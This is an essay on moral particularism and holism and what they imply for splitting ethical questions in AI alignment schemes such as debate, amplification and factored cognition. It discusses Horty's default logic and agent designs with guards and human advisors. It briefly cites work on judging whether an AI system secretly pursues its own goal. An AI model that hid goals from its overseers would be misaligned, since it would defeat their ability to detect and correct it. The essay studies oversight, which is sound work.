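A sub-answer may also be wrong because X gives it out of context. If H asks how much a promise counts, X can fairly answer 3. If H asks whether the cousin's threats are themselves a reason to drive to the airport, X can fairly answer 0. But H would not learn from these answers that the threats cancel the promise.

Even when H has all the relevant facts, the mistake can occur in combining them. A person who reads "she promised" next to "her cousin threatened her" will probably see the connection. H′, the model that learns to imitate H, may not account for it if few of H's recorded sessions involved threats. It could learn to add the usual weights, since that would reproduce H's answers in most cases.

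Debate works well in Ana's case. Alice says that Ana should go because she promised, Bob mentions the threats, and Alice has no good reply. Bob needs only one successful objection to win, and here one objection is enough to settle whether Ana should go.

The rule causes trouble when facts matter only in combination. Suppose there were no threats, and Bob argues instead that nobody ever took Ana's promise seriously. She said yes half-jokingly, her cousin laughed, and neither has mentioned it since. Any one of these facts is consistent with a real promise, but together they suggest that there never was one. Alice picks out the joking tone and observes that people often make sincere promises that way. A judge who considers only that point will agree with her, so Bob loses even though he is right about the promise. Alice could have done the same with the laughter or the silence.

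### The doubts of debate's inventors

Irving and colleagues noted a version of this problem in 2018. They wrote that letting an opponent challenge any part of a debater's summary works "perfectly" when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but may not give the right result in general.

In the prime-counting debate, addition helps because a wrong total always contains a wrong part for Bob to attack. In Ana's case, the total can be wrong even though every part would be correct for an ordinary promise. To find the mistake, Bob has to bring in the threats, which are a different part of the case. He won't find it by asking smaller and smaller questions about the promise, such as what exactly Ana said and when.

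Their informal game with photographs of cats and dogs has the same helpful structure as the prime-counting debate. Both debaters see the photograph, but the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. Each debater may reveal one. Alice truthfully says that the animal is a cat and points to its green eye. Bob, who has to lie, says that the green patch is a blade of grass beside a dog. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below the patch. The argument narrows until they disagree about one pixel, which Alice reveals. The pixel has the same colour whatever the rest of the picture contains, so the judge can settle the dispute by looking at it alone.

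Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game. On moral questions, they particularly worried that judges might hold on to sentiments that were wrong from the start. That problem comes from people's biases and could arise even if atomism were true. To test for it, they suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased and measuring whether the bias changes as debates grow from one step to two or three.

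Two of their other doubts are closer to the particularists' concerns. People routinely reason with concepts that they cannot formalize, and such reasoning is hard to debate when the judge can't check it mechanically. A sound argument may also combine evidence in a way that the judge doesn't understand, and a debater might be unable to convince the judge that the method is valid. The theory of computation suggests that a sufficiently sophisticated judge could overcome these difficulties. But Irving and colleagues warned that this may not hold if "humans cannot formalize their criteria for judgment", and McDowell thinks that good moral judges cannot formalize theirs.

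### What follows about adding weights

People who accept the argument from holism could draw weaker or stronger conclusions from it. They might reject only additive scoring, in which each feature has a fixed weight. They might also reject any rule fixed in advance for combining the parts, or even reject splitting ethical questions into parts at all.

Additive scoring is the easiest of these to refute, since it takes only the example of Ana's promise. It doesn't require full holism, which is a much stronger claim. Lechler's *Particularists’ Reasons for Action* quotes Berker's definition, on which every feature that provides a reason in one possible context provides the opposite reason, or none, in some other. Someone who thinks most reasons never vary can still agree that coercion cancels a promise, and one such interaction is enough to make fixed weights give wrong totals.

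Tucker defends a more careful way of adding up reasons. Dancy had complained that scales are a bad model for reasons, because a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever you put next to it. Tucker answers that physical weight depends on circumstances too, since a phone weighs less in space than on Earth. He distinguishes a reason's default weight from its *embedded weight*, which is its weight in a particular context. A coerced promise has a default weight but an embedded weight of zero. His method is to find the embedded weights first and then add them. For Ana these are 0, +2 and −4, which add up to the correct total of −2.

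Tucker applies the same idea to benefits that count for less as more people receive them. Suppose that helping Bert counts 10, helping Ernie counts 10, and helping both counts 18. Holists can still use addition here, even though 18 is less than 10 + 10, because each benefit may weaken the other, so that each counts 9 when you can help both.

This is less useful to someone who has to judge the parts separately. Nobody could know that Bert's benefit counts 9 without knowing about Ernie. Tucker proposes to discover default weights by working backwards from verdicts about which acts are permissible, but H is asking subquestions because H doesn't yet have a verdict. H could work backwards from easy cases and use the resulting weights in a hard case, but would still have to find out what in that case changes them.

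Neither scheme requires anyone to add up the sub-answers. A human H can read that Ana's cousin threatened her and give the promise no weight. The objection to additive scoring therefore applies only if H scores the sub-answers and adds the scores.

### Fixed rules and Ross's objection

The formula with the interaction term is also a rule that someone could fix in advance, so Ana's case is no evidence against such rules. Even a bizarre rule can be written in one line. Lechler gives one that adds the strengths of two reasons but also subtracts 500 if the first has a strength of exactly 10. Ruling out every fixed rule requires the further claim that no rule of finite length leads from reasons to verdicts. Berker calls this claim *noncombinatorialism*, and it doesn't follow from holism.

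One can deny that principles settle every moral conflict without accepting holism. Ross thought that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, yet he held that no principle tells us which duty prevails when duties conflict. Berker explains why pluralists like Ross have to say this. If they had rules for settling every conflict, they could combine the duties and rules into a single master principle, and pluralists deny that any such principle exists.

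Ross would still object less than Dancy to splitting an ethical question. He could let separate copies of X find the reasons, provided that a person with good judgment then considered them all together, as H does in amplification. The difficulty comes when H′ replaces H, because H′ is a computer program, and a program is a finite rule even if it contains billions of numbers. But X is also a program, and so is an AI system trained only on whole cases. If no finite rule gives the right verdict in every possible case, none of these systems will always be right. So noncombinatorialism gives no special reason to avoid decomposition, and the choice between training methods should depend on which one produces the better approximation to the right verdicts.

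One can also avoid fixing the rule in advance. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that manages the correspondence of the head of a research group. She writes down what the agent should aim for, what it may not do and when it should ask her. Her instructions allow it to decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but that permission lapses if the journalist is an old collaborator. Baum and colleagues adopt holism as a working assumption and infer that she could never write a complete set of instructions, so she should repeatedly inspect what the agent has done and revise the instructions. If the instructions eventually became stable, Baum and colleagues would give up the assumption, at least for that kind of work.

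They also describe a week in which the agent declines a series of meetings. It has a good reason each time, such as a slot that is already full, but most of the people it turns away are students, whom the head of the group has a duty to supervise. The agent misses this pattern because it looks at the meetings one at a time. Its individual decisions are sensible but add up to a bad result, even though no reason has switched from favoring an action to counting against it. An atomist should therefore worry about this kind of mistake as much as a holist should.

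### Does holism rule out all decomposition?

Anyone who rejects every way of splitting an ethical question would have to show that sub-answers don't help at all, or that they do more harm than good. Campbell Brown's *The Composition of Reasons* (2013) comes closest to giving a reason to think so. Brown points out that pencils can be scattered around a room although no single pencil is scattered. Similarly, the reasons for buying a house can be strong together although each is weak alone. Brown argues for *wholism*, the view that the combined reason for an act, made up of all the individual reasons, is fundamental. On this view, one should weigh the combined reason first and then work down to its parts, so H, who asks for the weight of each part first, would be working in the wrong order.

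Wholism isn't the same as holism, and Brown rebuts two arguments for thinking that reasons depend on context. Wholism could therefore worry someone who has no sympathy for Dancy's views. But it is only about the weights of reasons, and many subquestions aren't about weights. For example, the sister's chance of carrying the gene doesn't depend on what the clinic owes the patient. H can ask separately about that chance, what treatments exist and what the consent form allows, and then weigh everything together.

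Christiano and colleagues concede that splitting a problem can be "much less efficient than considering the problem holistically". But for their purposes, the sub-answers only have to help a little, and particularists have no general reason to deny that they do. For McDowell, pointing out a feature of the case that someone has missed is a real argument, and H can learn of such a feature from a sub-answer.

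A person can also split a question in better and worse places. Sharadin (2024) makes this point in *Morality first?*. Developers who want AI systems to respond to human values mostly begin with moral values and leave others, such as humour, until later. Sharadin thinks this makes sense only if different kinds of value mostly interact by outweighing each other. In that case, a system could learn about each kind separately and then learn how to trade them off. But values also strengthen, weaken and disable one another. A joke may be funnier because its target is a bad person, and less funny if its target is someone everybody loves. A system that learned about humour without learning about morality would misjudge how funny the joke is in both cases.

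The same objection applies to an H who collects reasons separately and then weighs them, although Sharadin is writing about what a model learns, not how people supervise it. Sharadin does not argue that holism about value is true. It is enough that holism is a respectable option in philosophy and that, if it is true, training on one kind of value first will limit how good a system can become and may distort what it learns. Sharadin adds that one "needn't be a particularist" to accept that we can't understand each kind of value in isolation. This makes the warning hard to dismiss but leaves open how large the distortion would be.

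Representing every value correctly would not be enough for a system to determine what to do. For example, people tend to agree that free-riding pays if nobody finds out, but they disagree about whether to do it. Sharadin concludes that developers must either decide openly how their systems will trade off such values or leave the choice to users.

The alternative to starting with morality is to teach a system about all values at once, but that would take far more data, and even data about moral values alone are hard to collect. As a compromise, Sharadin suggests teaching the values that interact most, such as morality and prudence, together. H could do something similar in the clinic case by keeping the promise and the threats to the nurse in one subquestion and putting the genetics in another.

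## The generalist reply that context-dependence follows principles

H can put the promise and the threats to the nurse into one subquestion only because H already knows that threats can cancel promises. This is general knowledge that H did not learn by studying the clinic, and it applies just as well to Ana and her cousin. Generalists build their main reply to Dancy on knowledge of this kind. They can agree that a promise is a reason in one case and no reason in another, but they add that the difference between the cases may follow a rule.

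Väyrynen gives an example of such a rule: necessarily, the fact that you promised to do something is a reason to do it, unless you promised under deception or duress. The rule has no exceptions, yet it implies that whether a promise gives you a reason varies from case to case, as holists think. Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, explains why exceptionless rules and holism are so easy to combine. A generalization about a feature only has to sort the possible cases by whether the feature is a reason for an act, a reason against it, or no reason at all. If the cases fall into more than one group, the feature varies as holists claim, but a single sentence may still describe the sorting.

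Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend this reply at book length, think that Kant already held a view of this kind, combining moral principles with holism about happiness. On their reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, Kant believed that the happiness an act produces counts in its favour only if the happiness, and the way of getting it, are consistent with the categorical imperative (his supreme principle, which requires you to act only on policies that you could will everyone to follow). Otherwise it does not count at all, so the happiness that a swindler gets from a swindle is no reason for the swindle.

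Väyrynen's rule would give H two follow-up questions about any promise, whether anyone deceived the person who made it and whether anyone threatened them. But Väyrynen also gives a longer version, in which the promise must be informed and uncoerced, the promise must require nothing immoral, the person who received it must not have cancelled it, and some further conditions must hold, which he leaves blank. Holism's compatibility with principles shows only that someone might be able to fill in the blank. Until someone does, H has to judge whether the case contains something that belongs there.

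### Cosmic accidents

Dancy accepts that holism and principles are logically compatible. But he argues that if holism is true, principles could capture how reasons behave only by "cosmic accident", and that moral philosophers shouldn't spend their careers looking for such principles.

McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what moral properties are, and that holism doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that being good is the same thing as being a pleasure that isn't malicious. Then some pleasures are good and others are not, and a principle describes exactly which. That principle would be no more an accident than the fact that all water contains hydrogen. Few philosophers would accept this account of goodness, but it is enough to show that Dancy needs a further premise about the nature of morality to infer from holism that such a principle would be an accident.

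Schroeder suspects that Dancy's real target is narrower than moral principles in general. Ross thought that nothing could be a duty, even a *prima facie* one, unless some kinds of act were duties in their own right, whatever the circumstances. Other philosophers had said the same about wrongness and goodness. Holism is a good argument against this view, because there may be too few constant reasons to generate all the others. But a theory can be general without starting from constant reasons. Schroeder's example is the theory that whatever is wrong is wrong because God forbids it. On this theory no act is wrong in its own right, not even disobeying God, yet one principle covers every wrong act.

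Whether a pattern is an accident would matter to H mainly in unfamiliar cases. Väyrynen requires a genuine principle to hold in merely possible circumstances too, which a summary of past cases need not do. A checklist H had compiled from a thousand ordinary promises might work well at the clinic even if it were only a summary, but H would then have less reason to trust it for a promise an AI system had made on the patient's behalf.

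Almost everyone, including particularists, accepts that two acts can't differ morally unless they, or the worlds around them, differ in some other way. So if telling the sister is right, it would be right in any case that was the same in every non-moral respect. Nobody can use this generalization, though, because a complete description of the case would include the colour of the sister's shoelaces and a vast number of other irrelevant facts. It wouldn't explain why telling her is right, and H will never meet a second case that fits it.

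### Putting the context inside the reason

Some generalists reject holism itself, arguing that Dancy's examples leave out part of the reason. Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz have proposed such views. In Väyrynen's illustration, my *whole reason* to fix your bike includes more than my promise: the promise was uncoerced and informed, fixing the bike is morally permissible, and so on. This whole reason favours the repair wherever it occurs. If you threatened me into promising, the whole reason was never there, so it can't have changed from a reason into something else. Hooker thinks the distinction between reasons, enablers and disablers is unnecessary, and that particularism wouldn't follow even if the distinction held.

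The idea is attractive if you think that a complete reason must guarantee what it explains. Many philosophers assume this, according to Harvard University's handout, and Dancy's case for particularism depends on rejecting it. He can therefore say that the promise is all that favours fixing the bike, even though the same promise would have favoured nothing if you had extracted it by threats. Väyrynen doubts that comparing our judgments about examples will settle who is right, because those judgments differ about how much of the situation belongs to the reason.

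A further worry is that whole reasons may hardly ever recur. If Ana's reason for driving to the airport includes a large part of her circumstances, nobody else may ever have the same reason, and she won't have it again herself. It also becomes hard to say that she acts for this reason, because she has never thought about most of what is in it. These problems are more serious the longer the reason is. People make free, informed promises every day and often have them in mind when they act. The objection is much stronger if the "and so on" in Väyrynen's illustration never ends.

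Which side wins this argument makes little difference to how H should write subquestions. "A promise is a reason unless someone extracted it by deception or duress" and "an uncoerced and informed promise is a reason" apply to exactly the same cases, and H would have to check the same things under either. Whole reasons do suggest a way to divide the work. H should give each copy of X an entire reason to assess, with its conditions, rather than ask one copy about the promise and another about the threats. H must still judge where each reason ends, because a reason that takes in the whole situation makes the subquestion as hard as the original question.

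### Patterns in the use of moral words

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith base an argument for moral principles on how people learn moral words. A child hears adults call a finite number of acts right or wrong, then applies the words to new acts and mostly agrees with other people about them. If right acts had nothing in common that one could describe without moral words, it is hard to see what the child could have learned from the examples. So there must be some pattern in the non-moral facts that competent speakers follow.

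Schroeder classifies their view as one on which the basic moral principles are conceptual truths, so that anyone who fully understands moral words must accept them. Particularists are unlikely to grant this. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that the argument seems to rely on a definition of moral terms in non-moral ones, which nobody drawn to particularism would accept. McDowell would say that the child learns to see a likeness visible only to someone who shares the community's concerns. An observer who doesn't care about cruelty may see nothing that cruel acts have in common.

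However, McDowell's answer does not rule out a pattern. Someone who knew which acts people call cruel might later discover a feature that they all share, even though it was not part of the word's meaning. Particularists would need to show that no such feature exists, and they are unlikely to show this by reflecting on the meaning of "cruel".

People can follow a pattern without being able to state it, as they do with grammar, so this argument is more encouraging for those who train models on examples than for those who write subquestions. If children can learn the pattern from a limited number of cases, perhaps H′, the model that imitates H, can learn it from H's records. But knowing that a pattern exists would not give H a list of disablers, and H would have to rely on the same trained sense of when a word applies that McDowell describes.

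### What a wise person would have to check

McKeever and Ridge argue that the list of disablers must be finite. They start from the premise, which particularists also accept, that people sometimes know what is right.

First, people reach moral conclusions from limited information. The clinic's staff may be justified in deciding to tell the sister even though there is much about her they don't know. McKeever and Ridge think this would be impossible without some principles that hold at least when other things are equal. Next, they consider a person of practical wisdom, who can judge correctly even in new kinds of situation, so long as she has all the facts. An act is right or wrong because of its other features, so she must be able to recognize the features that are reasons. If holism is true, she must also be able to recognize whatever enables or disables them. Her mind is finite, so she could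 never finish checking if the things that might matter were endless. McKeever and Ridge conclude that there are fairly few possible reasons and disablers, and that they work in regular ways. The wise person grasps the resulting principles at least implicitly, much as someone may reason well without having heard of the rules of logic.

Schroeder objects that the first step seems to prove too much, because people draw general conclusions from limited evidence all the time. Someone who has seen a hundred white swans, and no others, may be justified in believing that all swans are white. It is far from clear that this depends on a true principle that if you have seen a hundred white swans then, other things being equal, all swans are white. Schroeder also objects to the second step's assumption that someone could judge correctly in every new situation. A particularist who believes in moral knowledge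 only has to say that people sometimes judge correctly. Schroeder grants that McKeever and Ridge support the assumption better when they discuss how people respond to fiction. Other critics suggest that moral wisdom is a skill that covers a wide range of cases but can fail in a completely novel one.

The most damaging objection concerns reasons for belief. McKeever and Ridge accept that anything can be a reason to believe anything, and that just about anything can defeat such a reason. Yet people know many things. If finite minds can cope with endless possible defeaters when they form beliefs about the weather, we need an explanation of why they couldn't in ethics. People presumably manage because knowledge doesn't require ruling out every possible defeater one by one. Väyrynen also asks for more explanation of why the limits of human knowledge should limit how complicated moral facts are.

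Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a finite checklist exists. Nobody has written it, and checking a very long one would have its own drawbacks. Philosophers therefore distinguish *standards*, principles that explain why acts are right, from *guides*, principles that help people to act well. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from investing, where "buy low and sell high" explains what success is but is useless as advice, while "have a diversified portfolio" is good advice. Väyrynen points out that a guide may be useful because it oversimplifies. "Killing is wrong" is reliable enough in ordinary life, even if some killings are permissible and the real explanation of why the others are wrong is more specific. H could therefore work from a short list of common disablers without believing it was complete, and judge when a case was unusual enough to need more thought.

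### Can a reason count in favour if no rule combines reasons?

Another objection to particularism, from Berker, is that nobody can explain what a reason is after giving up both the formula for reasons and the formula for verdicts. He uses an analogy with gravity. In Newton's physics, the force that one particle exerts on another depends only on their masses and the distance between them, and the total force on a particle is the sum of the separate forces. Berker then imagines a universe in which the force between two particles can vanish or reverse depending on where all the other particles are, and in which the forces sometimes add up, sometimes multiply, and sometimes combine in ways too complicated to write down. In that universe, it is unclear what it would mean to say that one particle exerts a force on another in a certain direction. You couldn't find out by removing the other particles,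 since the force might change, and you couldn't infer anything definite about the total force from it.

Berker then goes through the available definitions of a reason. Holists can't define a reason as a feature that would settle the matter alone, a test Dancy rejected, because whatever passes that test in one case passes it in every case. They also can't define it as a feature whose removal would make the act less right, because removing one feature may change what the others count for. In Dancy's example, friendship is a reason to do a favour for a friend, although it might have been even better to do the same thing for a stranger.

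The remaining option is the phrase particularists themselves prefer, that a reason "counts in favour" of an act, or of its being right. Berker thinks this makes sense only if the rule for combining reasons has a certain shape. Let r₁ and r₂ be the strengths of two reasons, with positive numbers for reasons in favour and negative numbers for reasons against. Suppose r₂ is −3, and we add another reason against the act, with a strength of −2, to see how the total changes.

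| Rule for the total | Without the added reason (r₁ = 0) | With it (r₁ = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ + r₂ | −3 | −5 |
| r₁³ + r₂ | −3 | −11 |
| r₁² + r₂ | −3 | +1 |
| r₁ × r₂ | 0 | +6 |

Under the first two rules, the added reason lowers the total, as a reason against should. Under the third it raises the total, so it is hard to see why we called it a reason against. Under the fourth, the effect depends on the other reason. If r₂ were +3, for example, the total would fall from 0 to −6. Berker calls a rule *quasi-additive* if every reason makes a discernible contribution in its own direction. The second rule is quasi-additive although it isn't simple addition. Most possible rules are not quasi-additive, and Berker asks how particularists could know that the true rule is quasi-additive if they also believe that nobody could write it down.

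Lechler is among those who have criticized this argument. One objection is that the two beliefs are at least consistent. Replacing r₁³ in the second rule with any other quantity that always rises as r₁ rises, and is zero when r₁ is zero, gives a quasi-additive rule. There are infinitely more ways for a quantity to rise than there are finite formulas, so some of these rules can't be written down. Particularists could then say that we know the true rule is quasi-additive because we know what "counting in favour" means. Berker replies that if we can learn this much about the rule from the meanings of words, we might also learn enough to reduce it to a finite formula. Perhaps we might, but he doesn't show that we would, and a curve that always rises can have many different shapes.

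Berker offers particularists two ways out. They could accept that a finite rule combines reasons into verdicts, but they would then have to debate what the rule is, for example whether the right act is the one with the most reason behind it or any act with enough. Or they could stop talking about separate reasons and say that the whole situation makes an act right or wrong. This second option would be the worst outcome for H, because a question such as "How strongly does the promise count?" would have no true answer, leaving only questions about plain facts. But particularists would also lose their main argument, which relies on examples of separate reasons that change from case to case.

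If H does ask about reasons, we can use Berker's condition to test H′. We take one of H′'s sessions about the clinic, increase the reported strength of a reason for telling the sister, and leave the other reported strengths unchanged. If the verdict then moves towards secrecy, H′ is not treating the sub-answer as a reason for telling her. We have to change the reported strengths rather than the facts of the case, because a change in the facts could properly change several reasons at once. The test can't show whether the original strengths were right, so that remains a matter of judgment.

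### Principles that allow exceptions

Several positions lie between a complete list of exceptions and no principles. Väyrynen defends *hedged* principles, which hold in suitable conditions and so allow exceptions. The hedge has to be informative. "Breaking promises is wrong, other things being equal" explains nothing if it only means that breaking promises is wrong except when it isn't. Väyrynen therefore looks for what makes a feature matter. Suppose economic inequality is bad when, and because, it results from unfairness or fails to benefit everyone. The same explanation then accounts for the exceptions, since an unequal distribution that is fair and leaves everyone better off lacks what makes the others bad.

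This could shorten H's checklist considerably. Suppose promises matter because they let one person freely give another something to rely on. Ana's promise under threat then fails because she didn't give it freely, and the half-joking promise that nobody took seriously fails because nobody relied on it. H could ask a copy of X whether Ana freely gave her cousin something to rely on, instead of asking separately about threats, jokes and everything else that can go wrong with a promise. However, answering that question takes more judgment than answering "Did anyone threaten her?", and H first needs the correct account of why promises matter.

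Under Holton's "that's it" clause, a principle applies only if no other principle and fact supersede it. H would then have one last question to ask after all the others, "Is that it?" The question works for any principle, but someone has to look over the whole case to answer it. Mark Lance and Margaret Little propose that moral generalizations are true in privileged or normal conditions. Lying is normally wrong, but conditions are not normal when a murderer at the door asks where your friend is, or in a game where deception is part of the fun. In the game, the principle about lying has lost its point, but no more important principle supersedes it. Their proposal therefore covers some exceptions that Holton's doesn't.

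A common complaint about holism is that if anything can be a reason in the right circumstances, killing may seem to matter no more deeply than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Lance and Little reply that killing is a reason against an act by default, so only its failure to count needs explaining, while shoelace colour needs some special circumstance to count at all. In *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007), McKeever and Ridge object to this use of defaults. In *Particularism and Default Reasons* (2004), Väyrynen argues that defaults can't support particularism specifically, and that "normal" can't mean "frequent" here, because how often a default reason counts depends on how the world happens to be.

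That last point matters for using "Is this a normal case of promising?" as a subquestion, because a copy of X might answer by estimating how common such cases are. In a country where officials routinely extract promises by threats, coerced promises would be common but still abnormal in the sense that Lance and Little need. With defaults, H can start by presuming that a promise counts and looking for something that stops it from counting, and can ignore the shoelaces unless someone explains why they matter. But H still needs to understand the point of a promise to recognize that the promise has lost it.

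### Horty's logic of defaults

In *Reasons as Defaults*, John Horty (2007) works out exact rules for how such defaults could behave and applies them to Dancy's argument. He uses default logic, a branch of logic in which new information can overturn a conclusion. A *default* is a rule that leads from a fact to a conclusion unless something interferes, and the fact that triggers the default is a reason for the conclusion. Some defaults have higher priority than others. A higher-priority default can defeat a lower one that conflicts with it, and a default can also *exclude* another, which removes it from consideration.

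Ana's case needs three defaults:

- D1: if Ana promised to go, go.
- D2: if going means getting up before four, stay at home.
- D3: if her cousin threatened her into promising, exclude D1.

D1 ranks above D2. If Ana promised freely, both apply and conflict, and D1 takes priority, so she should go. The early start is still a reason to stay in bed, but the promise outweighs it. If her cousin threatened her, D3 applies and excludes D1, so the promise is no reason to go. Nothing then opposes D2, so Ana should stay in bed.

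The account is generalist because the same three rules cover both cases, and holist because the promise is a reason in only one of them. D3 doesn't favour staying at home, so if Ana had another good reason to go, such as an emergency that ranked above her sleep, the threats would not count against it. If her cousin's threats were obviously a joke, a fourth default could in turn exclude D3, and the promise would count again. Schroeder concludes that reasons may seem to defy generalization because statements about them already are generalizations, which sum up the effect of all the defaults in play.

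A ranking does not add reasons together, however. On the numbers used earlier for Ana, neither her promise nor her friend's benefit outweighs the burden of going, but the two together do. If we rank the defaults by those strengths, the burden outranks each of them and Ana stays at home, even when she promised freely. Ranking the promise above the burden fixes that case, but then she would also have to go when her friend gained nothing. A designer could add a default for a promise combined with a benefit, but would need to do the same for every other combination that matters.

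With Horty's logic, H would first find the defaults that apply, then ask whether anything excludes them, and only then ask which of the remaining ones ranks highest. H would also have to record explicitly that threats work by exclusion, which H′ could easily miss if it only saw H's verdicts. But somebody has to write and rank the defaults, and the logic doesn't help H recognize that what the cousin said was a threat.

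### Reasons and priorities in GRACE

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) adapts Horty's logic to control an AI agent. In GRACE, a Moral Module uses defaults to work out which kinds of action are permissible. The agent, which may be a neural network of almost any design, chooses the most effective action of a permissible kind. A third component, the Guard, checks the choice and can block it. A Moral Advisor, who may be a person or a committee, watches the agent and objects when it acts wrongly, giving the reason and the kind of action it should have taken.

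They illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist that starts with two defaults: protect private information and, ranked higher, follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the module directs the agent to protect it, and the agent does nothing. The advisor objects that the agent should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module adds a default to report such risks and ranks it above the privacy default, the only one that had applied.

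Later the patient sends the same message and asks the therapist not to intervene. All three defaults now apply. Reporting the risk outranks privacy, but it has no ranking against respecting the patient's wishes, because the two had never conflicted before. The module therefore permits the agent to do either. The agent decides, perhaps by estimating how great the danger is and whether an intervention would work. If it decides to phone someone, the Guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

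The advisor never has to write a complete list of reasons in advance, and anyone can inspect and dispute the accumulated rules. But each correction is a generalization from one case. If the module learned that reporting harm outranks privacy when a patient plans to hurt himself, it would apply the same ranking to a patient who plans to run a marathon on an injured knee, until the advisor objected again. Jahn and colleagues expect this to be manageable because they think that what counts as a reason usually stays the same across settings, but Dancy would deny that we can assume this.

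The design, as they describe it, also ranks defaults without letting one exclude another. Suppose a patient's husband has forced her to tell the therapist that she doesn't want to talk about her family. This triggers the default about following her wishes. The advisor could overrule it with a higher-ranked default that tells the agent to discuss the family whenever someone has threatened the patient, but then the agent would raise the subject even though she may have nothing to say about it. The advisor instead needs a rule that her coerced wish doesn't count. Horty's excluding defaults could supply that rule, but someone would still have to notice that her husband was in the room to apply it.

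## The reply from defenders of debate and amplification

Defenders of debate and amplification can answer the argument from holism without taking a position on moral principles. If it matters who was in the room when a patient expressed a wish, H can ask a copy of X, "Who was in the room?" H can do this without knowing any rule about coerced wishes, and even if no such rule exists.

### Asking for facts instead of weights

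The argument from holism is most persuasive when H asks a copy how strongly a promise of secrecy counts, because the copy then has to judge a reason without knowing the case. But holism is a view about how facts count morally, so it doesn't apply to questions about whether they are true. Without having a view on anything else, a copy can report whether the patient threatened the nurse. Many of the subquestions in the transit example from Christiano and colleagues are also factual, such as how long passengers would wait and what comparable projects have cost.

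When H does want to know how much something counts, H can put earlier answers into the question: "The patient got this promise by threatening a nurse. How strong a reason does the promise give for keeping the secret?" The procedure allows this because H asks the subquestions in order, and each copy of X can start after the previous one finishes.

One of the five algorithmic tasks in the 2018 experiments even depends on it. The model receives a table, f, that assigns a number from 1 to 8 to every pair of numbers in that range, and a list of 64 definitions, such as "y is 3" or "x is f(y, z)". To find x, the program that plays H looks up the definition of x and asks copies of X for the values of y and z. If the answers are 3 and 5, it then looks up f(3, 5). The table need not follow any pattern, so learning that y is 3 may reveal nothing about x without knowing z. Few of Dancy's examples depend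 on context this much. X still learned the task, because the last question, f(3, 5), contained both numbers.

In that task, however, the program can work out which values it needs from the definition of x, whereas nothing in a patient's file shows that the force of a promise depends on what happened to the nurse. Suppose a copy looking for test results finds a note that the nurse left the room in tears. H asked only about genetics, so the copy doesn't mention the note, and H, who has never seen it, doesn't think to ask about it.

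X can read the whole file, so H could ask X directly whether anything in it stops the promise from counting. But X has to learn how to answer that question from H, who can't read the whole file and would have to split the question again. H might ask of each page, "Does this page suggest that the nurse did not promise freely?" This works if one page records the threat, but less well if the nurse's tears are on one page, a sudden change of shift is on another and a vague complaint is on a third, since each has an innocent explanation. H would have to collect even faint suspicions and consider them together.

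A copy can at least refuse to guess. In the experiments, the program playing H returned a question mark when the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Similarly, if H asks a copy how strong a promise is, the copy could reply that it depends on how the patient got the promise, and H could then ask about that. This helps only with conditions the copy can think of.

Some proponents of debate now emphasize that deciding what is relevant takes judgment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, consider AI systems that research the safety of their successors. To estimate whether a new system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own, someone has to decide how much each experiment bears on this, and experts may disagree. They point out that existing schemes assume a single person can answer each subquestion clearly and correctly. They still think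 splitting a question is useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far this holds in their own field. At the clinic, "Did the patient threaten the nurse?" is clearly easier than "Should we tell the sister?", but it is much less clear that "Which facts about the promise matter?" is easier too.

### The step that nobody can split

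Even with all the right facts, someone has to judge what they mean together, and amplification leaves this to H. H can read all the replies about the clinic, notice that the threats undermine the promise and reach a verdict on the whole case, much as McDowell's good judge would. Alternatively, a final copy of X could answer the original question with the sub-answers in front of it. That copy should do better than one without them, which is enough for Christiano and colleagues, who only need the parts to help "at all". The finished model may also learn to treat the whole problem at once.

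But if H has to weigh everything at the end, splitting the question has improved H's information, but H still faces the whole ethical difficulty. "At all" is also a weak standard, because it compares X with the sub-answers to X without them, not to a person who has read the whole file. The finished model's ability to consider the case as a whole doesn't help much either, because X learns by matching the answers that H, or H's imitator, puts together. If H regularly overlooks threats, a model that noticed them would match H's answers less well than one that overlooked them too.

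Plain facts can be hard to combine as well. Suppose three copies each report a piece of evidence that the sister already knows about the disease, and each piece is four times as likely if she knows as if she doesn't. If H starts at even odds and the pieces are independent, the odds that she knows are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If all three pieces come from a single remark by an aunt, the odds are 4 to 1. In that case H would greatly overestimate the odds by multiplying, even though every copy reported its evidence accurately.

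Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an example of ten research papers that all depend on one assumption. They add that a group of papers can be connected in this way even when no two of them are. They think existing schemes have no satisfactory way to recombine such answers, and that debate in particular treats an argument as a chain of deductions. Dancy's argument for holism also began with reasons for belief, so asking only for facts does not avoid holism altogether.

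Harth's essay *Intuition* begins from the point that amplification and debate both contain a step that nobody can split. One person has to do this step in their head, whether that means answering a question after receiving the sub-answers, as in amplification, or judging the last statement, as in debate.

The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that a tree of questions can solve arbitrarily hard problems with only a short stretch of human reasoning at each point. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes a hard test of it in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*. The test is to give people who know no differential geometry ten minutes each and have them solve the last problem in a textbook on it. None of them has time to read the book.

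Harth quotes an argument by Shah against the hypothesis. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan could answer some very difficult problems immediately. As Shah tells it, Ramanujan explained that he had asked himself what the answer should be, seen that it should be a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one. It is hard to find any step here that he could have handed to an assistant. Someone who sees at once that a promise doesn't count may be equally unable to hand over part of that judgment.

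Harth replies that intuition is not a special kind of thinking. People catch balls and do simple sums without knowing how their brains do it, and they speak of intuition only when they can't explain the result afterwards. A mathematician may feel sure that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later. She will then cite the proof instead of intuition, although she was convinced before she found it.

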